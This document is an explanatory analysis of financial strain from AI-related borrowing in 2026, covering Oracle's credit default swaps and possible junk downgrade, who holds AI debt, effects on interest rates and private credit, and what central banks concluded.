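A default by Oracle would probably come during a wider slump in AI, when sellers of default protection were losing money elsewhere, so they charge more than the loss they expect. Microsoft's bonds show how large this extra charge can be. Applying the same formula to the 65 basis point spread on its ten-year notes gives a 5% chance of default in five years, which hardly anyone would believe of an AAA company. If the extra charge makes up half the price of protection on Oracle, the December price implies a real chance of default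 of about 15%.

Banks also buy CDS for reasons unrelated to their view of Oracle. A bank that makes a large construction loan for an Oracle data center normally sells most of it to other lenders. Matt McQueen of Bank of America said this could take nine to twelve months instead of three, leaving banks with more risk to hedge. Andrew Weinberg of the hedge fund Saba Capital Management called such buyers "captive flow". He said many hedge funds, including his own, were glad to sell them protection on the big technology companies, most of which had little debt.

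Trading grew quickly as a result. Investors traded about $9.2 billion of Oracle CDS in the ten weeks to December 5, 2025, up from $410 million a year earlier, according to a Barclays analysis in Treasury & Risk (2025). For many of the other companies, such contracts had barely existed. Between July and the end of 2025, the number of dealers quoting prices rose from one to six for Alphabet and from three to five for Amazon. Even so, the contracts outstanding in February 2026 covered only about $895 million of Alphabet's debt and $687 million of Meta's, after subtracting trades that cancel out. A few large orders can move the price in a market this small.

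Traders can also profit without a default. Altana's protection cost $5,000 a year for each $1 million of debt. If Altana still held the contract in December 2026, it could have sold the contract for a gain of roughly $100,000. Because Oracle's CDS are easy to trade, some buyers probably use them to bet against AI in general. The price of Oracle's CDS rose in July after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that competes with OpenAI's.

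These distortions don't explain away the increase, though, because Oracle's bonds have fallen too. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on December 4, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that yield, the 4.95% notes due in 2031 that Oracle sold in February would be worth about 88 cents on the dollar. Subtracting the CDS price of 3.85 percentage points from the yield leaves about 4.6%, close to what a Treasury bond of that length would have yielded. If banks' hedging had been the main cause of the increase, the CDS price would probably be well above the bonds' spread over Treasuries.

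A low bond price can also exaggerate the risk of default. In November 2025 Axios reported that a 30-year Oracle bond was trading at 65 cents on the dollar. It must have been an older bond with a low coupon, because Oracle's newest 30-year bond, with a coupon of 5.95%, would have yielded about 9.5% at that price, far more than investors were demanding then. Most of the older bond's loss in value came from rising interest rates, so its 8% fall since October was a better measure of the new worry about Oracle.

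### What a fall to junk would force investors to do

Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index in July. That index uses the middle rating when all three agencies rate a bond, so another cut by S&P would remove Oracle only if Moody's or Fitch also lowered its rating by two steps.

If that happened, the index would drop Oracle's bonds at the end of the month. Funds that track the index would have to sell about $18 billion if they owned 15% of the bonds. Managers who choose their own bonds often have more time to sell, but many have promised clients to hold only investment-grade debt.

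Life insurers usually don't have to sell bonds that are downgraded, but regulators make them hold more of their own money, or capital, against riskier bonds. If the requirement rose from $2 to $3 for each $100 of bonds, an insurer with $1 billion of Oracle's debt would need another $10 million of capital. Some insurers would sell to avoid this, especially if they expected further downgrades.

Junk-bond funds would be the natural buyers, but the US junk market is worth only about $1.5 trillion, and many of its funds limit any one company to about 2% of their holdings. If every investor in that market bought up to that limit, they would own $30 billion of Oracle's bonds, about a quarter of the total. The rest would have to stay with insurers and other investors willing to hold them, or be sold at a lower price.

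Much of that fall may already have happened. Investors who expect forced selling try to sell first, and Oracle's bonds already yield as much as junk bonds. The remaining danger to a broad investment-grade fund is small. Oracle was about 1.3% of the index in August, so a further 15% fall in its bonds would cost the fund about 0.2%.

The consequences for Oracle could be more serious. It would probably lose access to commercial paper, the short-term borrowing that highly rated companies use, though it owed only $1.5 billion of this in May. It would also need to raise money for data centers from a much smaller group of lenders, which is a larger problem. Its $10 billion bank credit line would help for a while but would cover less than a quarter of the deficit S&P expects in fiscal 2027.

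### An exception or the first case?

Oracle already differed from the other four hyperscalers before the current worries. Its debt was about four times EBITDA in January 2026, while theirs was well below one. The older business it can fall back on is also smaller, and its software revenue is shrinking. Meta's rating would have to fall seven steps from AA- to reach junk. A default by Oracle would therefore be weak evidence of whether Alphabet or Microsoft could repay.

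But investors have also begun to distinguish Meta from the strongest borrowers, much as they did Oracle. In January, Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded 1.56 percentage points more than Microsoft's, and Meta's yielded 0.70 more. For new bonds issued in the autumn and due in 2046, the gaps were 2.50 points for Oracle and 1.20 for Meta. Both gaps had grown by more than half, though part of the increase in each comes from comparing longer bonds.

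SpaceX is stronger evidence that the problem extends beyond Oracle's old debts. Its CDS price reached a record 296 basis points in November, which implies about a 22% chance of default. Yet it had $93.5 billion of cash, more than all its liabilities, and earned $4.4 billion in the third quarter. Since its current finances can't explain the price, investors are probably charging for what they expect it to spend and borrow. CoreWeave's CDS price reached 1,314 basis points, which implies a 68% chance of default by Scott's estimate.

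Oracle is closer to a junk rating than the other hyperscalers, but investors worry about them for the same reasons. They are all spending heavily before the revenue arrives, and some of that revenue depends on the same AI laboratories. If OpenAI failed to pay, Oracle could default on its debt. Meta's and Amazon's creditors would more likely face lower bond prices and perhaps a downgrade, unless those companies kept borrowing for years after the revenue had disappointed.

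## Has the strain spread beyond technology bonds?

By December 2026 Oracle and Meta were paying much more to borrow than at the start of the year. This could endanger the wider economy, as Mark Zandi feared, only if losses weakened banks and insurers, made borrowing harder for companies unrelated to AI, or halted construction. Torsten Slok separately worried that AI borrowing would raise interest rates for everyone. Little of this had happened by early December, although investors were pulling money out of some private lending funds.

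### Who holds the AI debt?

The Federal Reserve estimates that publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion in October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. The table gives a rough split of this debt among investors, based on the assumption that each group owns the same share of AI bonds as it does of all corporate bonds. The last column shows what each group would lose if the bonds fell by 10%, about as much as Meta's long-term bonds fell between April and November.

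| Holder | Share of all corporate bonds | AI debt, if held in proportion | Loss if AI bonds fall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 29% | $310 billion | $31 billion |
| Insurance companies | 28% | $310 billion | $31 billion |
| Mutual funds and exchange-traded funds | 23% | $260 billion | $26 billion |
| Pension funds | 9% | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| All others | 11% | $120 billion | $12 billion |
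| Total | 100% | $1.1 trillion | $110 billion |

Life insurers probably own more than this because they prefer long bonds, but they can usually hold a bond until it matures. A loss of $110 billion would be about 0.6% of the value of all corporate bonds in the Fed's data. The whole $1.1 trillion is a little over 3% of US GDP, whereas home mortgages were about 70% of GDP before the 2008 crisis.

The exposure is growing quickly because AI makes up a larger share of new bonds than of existing ones. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade bonds sold by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to the Fed. The share is much lower for the hyperscalers alone. The five companies accounted for 11% of US investment-grade sales through July, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell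 more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or around 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That percentage implies total issuance of about $3.8 trillion, so the Bank was probably counting bonds sold worldwide.

Private loans are harder to trace, and they include much of the riskier debt. Eufinger and Sakasai point out that these deals tie the hyperscalers to insurers and nonbank lenders in ways that were largely absent before 2024. Leverage at the largest life insurers was also near its historical high in the autumn, according to a summary of the Fed's November report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). For example, an insurer might have $12 of assets for every $1 of its own capital and keep 5% of its assets in AI debt. If that debt lost 20% of its value, the insurer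 would lose 1% of its assets, or 12% of its capital. It would survive, but it might stop making new loans for a while.

EconoTimes reported that the Fed includes the largest US banks' nearly $1 trillion of AI-related exposure in its annual stress test and has described the banking system as sound and resilient. In the 2025 test, the largest banks had enough capital to absorb more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses. A 10% loss on all of their AI-related exposure, including loans to electric utilities, would cost them about $100 billion. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI bust that severe would probably bring a recession, and banks would lose money on other loans too.

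One investor can also hold the same risk several times without noticing. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an institution that owns a hyperscaler's shares, a data center fund and a private credit fund that lends to computing companies. It also has money with an insurer that holds securities backed by infrastructure. The institution's reports would list these as separate kinds of investment, although they all depend on demand for AI.

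Suppose a $10 billion pension fund owns $1 billion of hyperscalers' shares, $200 million of their bonds, $100 million of a data center fund and $50 million of private AI loans. In an AI bust, the shares fall 40%, the bonds 10%, the data center fund 30% and the loans 20%. The pension fund loses $460 million, or 4.6% of its assets, with $400 million of the loss coming from the shares. Its trustees would learn more about their exposure to AI by examining the stock portfolio than by searching for hidden debt.

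### Have other companies had to pay more to borrow?

The average investment-grade spread was 76 basis points at the end of December 2025. On November 5, 2026, the average for companies outside AI was 77, and at the end of that month Brill still put the market's spread in the high 70s. Meanwhile, US corporate bond issuance was $1.9 trillion through August, up 29.8% from a year earlier.

The broad rise in spreads that Apollo's analysts warned of in January has not happened. In *Chief Investment Officer*, John Queen of Capital Group described "a tale of two markets", with wide spreads for hyperscalers and narrow ones for most other borrowers. Investors seem to have treated AI debt as a separate risk and demanded higher yields on it, but not on the rest of the market.

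The narrow spreads are weaker evidence about what would happen in a bust. Brill told the magazine that banks, utilities and industrial companies are also benefiting from AI spending, and that nobody really knows what their credit would look like without it. A utility that has built a power plant for a data center looks like a safe borrower while the data center is running. If the data center's tenant left, the utility would still have to pay for the plant, with fewer customers to charge. Investment-grade spreads were also narrow in early 2007, so they can reflect investors' current mood more than future losses.

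Junk bonds should show trouble earlier because their issuers have less room for error. According to Yicai's summary, junk-bond spreads widened slightly between the Fed's May and November reports, while investment-grade spreads barely changed. Both were still narrower than their long-run medians. The move was small for a market in which AI made up about 18% of new bonds.

The strain is much more visible among smaller companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, whose bonds yield 15%, but these companies are still a small part of the junk bond market. PIMCO counted $58 billion of bonds tied to data centers in the first part of 2026, excluding the hyperscalers' own. Not all of these were junk, but even if they had been, they would have made up only about 4% of the $1.5 trillion junk bond market.

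Private credit funds are in worse shape. The Fed found that prices of business development companies had fallen, that investors were taking out more money than they put in, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals. Many of these funds let investors withdraw only about 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1 billion, they get $500 million and have to wait for the rest. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but it can frighten other investors into asking for their money before they need it.

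It is unclear how much of this has to do with data centers. Business development companies lend mostly to midsize private businesses, many of which sell software. Investors in these lenders may worry more that AI will succeed and take the borrowers' customers than that it will fail.

Eufinger and Sakasai found that, among listed US companies, the industries most exposed to AI have less debt relative to earnings than other industries. The median ratio of debt to EBITDA was 2.85 in highly exposed industries, such as finance and professional services, and about 3.9 in the others. This is good news for owners of ordinary corporate bonds. It is less relevant to private credit, because companies that borrow there usually aren't listed and tend to carry more debt.

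### How much did AI borrowing raise interest rates?

The yield on the ten-year Treasury note was 4.17% in mid-January. By late October it had risen to about 4.90%, judging by the price of Microsoft's new bonds. The 30-year yield reached 5.31% over the summer, the highest since 2007, according to Patterson and Mallaby. An increase of this size matters far more to the economy than the spread on Meta's bonds, because it raises the cost of mortgages and government debt.

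Some of the rise in yields had nothing to do with AI. The Fed's May report attributed part of an increase in the term premium to tensions in the Middle East, according to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026). The term premium is the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, and it is the part of the yield most likely to rise when many new bonds are issued. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes multi-year highs in euro area government bond yields too. Because governments there compete with far less AI debt, the high yields suggest shared causes such as energy prices and deficits.

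If AI debt affects long-term interest rates in the same way as federal debt, it would have raised them by roughly 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that these rates rise by 0.02 to 0.03 points when federal debt rises by 1% of GDP. The $680 billion of AI debt that the Fed counted by October is about 2% of GDP.

By the Dallas Fed estimate, AI bonds add about an eighth as much long-term risk as new Treasury debt, which implies a smaller effect on interest rates. A $2 trillion federal deficit is about 6% of GDP, so by the same rule of 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points per 1% of GDP, it raises rates by 0.12 to 0.18 points. AI bonds would raise them by an eighth of that, or about 0.02 points.

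AI borrowing would then explain about 0.06 points of the 0.73 point rise in the ten-year yield, or less than a tenth. That would add about $16 a month to the payment on a new $400,000 mortgage. The true effect could be larger, since the rule describes long-run averages and the market was already financing huge deficits in 2026. Heavy bond sales can also move yields for a few days, as Amazon's may have done in March.

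The rule also leaves out the effect of the construction. If spending on data centers keeps the economy growing quickly, the Fed has a reason to keep short-term interest rates higher, and Treasury yields rise with them. The effect would be the same if the companies paid in cash. Slok is right about the direction of the effect, but AI bonds seem to be a minor reason why American borrowers paid more in 2026.

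### How did bonds behave when AI shares fell?

The sharpest test so far came on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web. That left it about 12% below its October record. MarketWatch reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both lost a record amount of market value that day, then recovered some of it on Friday.

The average spread on bonds outside AI was almost the same as in September. The spread on AI bonds was about 33 basis points wider, which lowers the price of a bond with a duration of 8.4 by nearly 3%. AI bonds made up 5.14% of the investment-grade index in late October, so a fund tracking the index would have lost about 0.14% from this widening.

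Share prices stayed low for the next month. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on December 4, slightly below its level on November 5, Xinhua reported. Oracle's debt and shares both weakened that day. Lauren Wagandt of T. Rowe Price had feared that bonds would weaken along with shares, but this was still unusual among investment-grade companies.

In April 2026, Fortune reported that Fed staff were more worried about share prices than about technology debt. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, similarly said on November 10 that disappointing returns on AI could cause a large correction in share prices (EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026)). The amounts at stake support this ranking. Josh Bivens considered a $10 trillion fall in share values, which is about 90 times the $110 billion that investors would lose if all AI bonds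 fell by 10%. By his method, the fall in shares would reduce spending by $200 billion, and the fall in bonds would reduce it by about $2 billion.

The damage from losses also depends on who bears them. Investors lost far more on shares between 2000 and 2002 than they later lost on subprime mortgages, but the mortgages did much more damage because banks with very little capital had bought them with short-term loans. The Fed staff's ranking therefore depends on AI debt staying with investors who don't have to sell when prices fall. Hedge funds may have to, since their leverage had reached its highest level since the Fed's data began in 2013. Their borrowing is concentrated in a few large funds and supports bets on Treasuries, shares and other assets, so losses on AI stocks could force them to sell government bonds.

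### What would a halt in construction cost?

Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. This is much less than the companies spend, mainly because GDP leaves out imports and most of the chips come from Asia. Slok's figure of 1% of GDP measures spending on construction, so it also includes money that goes abroad. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the losses if the building stopped.

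The US economy normally grows by about 2% a year, so losing 0.3% would slow it without causing a recession. But a halt in construction would probably coincide with a fall in share prices, and Furman estimates that the total gain from AI is about 0.6% when the stock market boom is included. If shares lost $10 trillion, Bivens's method implies that spending would fall by 0.6% of GDP. Adding the lost construction brings the total to 0.9%, nearly half of a normal year's growth.

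A halt would also do more damage the longer the boom lasts. If construction triples to Slok's expected peak of 3% of GDP and imports take the same share of the money, a halt would reduce GDP by about 0.9% through lost construction, or by 1.5% with the same fall in shares. That would leave the economy barely growing even before laid-off workers cut their spending and lenders became more cautious, which would make a recession likely.

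The Bank for International Settlements wrote in June 2026 that investment booms in canals, railroads and the internet ended in reversals that caused "economy-wide recessions", according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). It thought disappointing returns on AI investment could lead to "a protracted investment bust" this time too.

Those recessions varied widely in depth, partly because of who had lent the money. In 1873 the American bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after putting its funds into a railroad, and a banking panic and a long depression followed. The 2001 recession was mild by comparison, and no large US bank failed, even though telecom companies defaulted on huge amounts of bonds. Bond investors and insurers hold most AI debt, so 2001 is the closer parallel.

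### What did the central banks conclude?

The major central banks all named AI as a risk in their autumn reports, but none described a crisis under way. Stability reports list what could go wrong, so a warning in one is not a forecast. A statement by the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, is more informative. He said in November that staff had started to model outcomes for AI ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. The data in the Fed's November report ends on October 28, before the worst of the fall in share prices.

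The Bank of England was somewhat more worried in its report of November 26, published three weeks after the worst day for shares. It concluded that the scale and breadth of AI financing were making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, Dow Jones reported. Share prices still looked too high by some measures after the sell-off, according to a summary by the Hong Kong news site Now Finance (2026). The Bank also thought financing had become so complex, circular and opaque that trouble in one market was increasingly likely to spread to another.

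The European Central Bank (ECB) was concerned about circular financing for a different reason, writing that it makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. When a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips, the sale counts as demand but doesn't show that anyone outside the industry wants the product. Lenders who judge a data center by its signed contracts face the same problem.

Regulators were less worried about banks. The Bank of England judged in July that the UK banking system was strong enough to support households and businesses in a crisis (Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026)). In November it announced plans to lower capital floors for banks while keeping its 13% capital benchmark for the major ones, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). It probably wouldn't lower the floors if it expected AI losses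 to bring down a bank soon. The ECB likewise thought high capital made euro area banks resilient, but considered investment funds and other nonbanks vulnerable because many of their holdings could fall in value together.

Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, has asked whether AI is becoming another sector that is "too big to fail" (The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*). The comparison with banks is loose, because customers of a large bank that fails can lose access to their money overnight, whereas a bankrupt data center can keep running under a new owner. A government might still face pressure to rescue AI companies if their falling share prices hurt pensions and jobs.

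In the Bank of England's most worrying scenario, problems with energy, government debt and AI financing all arrive at once. Central banks would normally cut interest rates to soften an AI bust, but that would be hard if an oil shock were keeping inflation high. Governments would also have less room to spend if investors were already demanding high yields on their debt. The same fall in AI investment would then do more harm than it would have done in 2001, when the Fed cut interest rates by almost five percentage points within a year.
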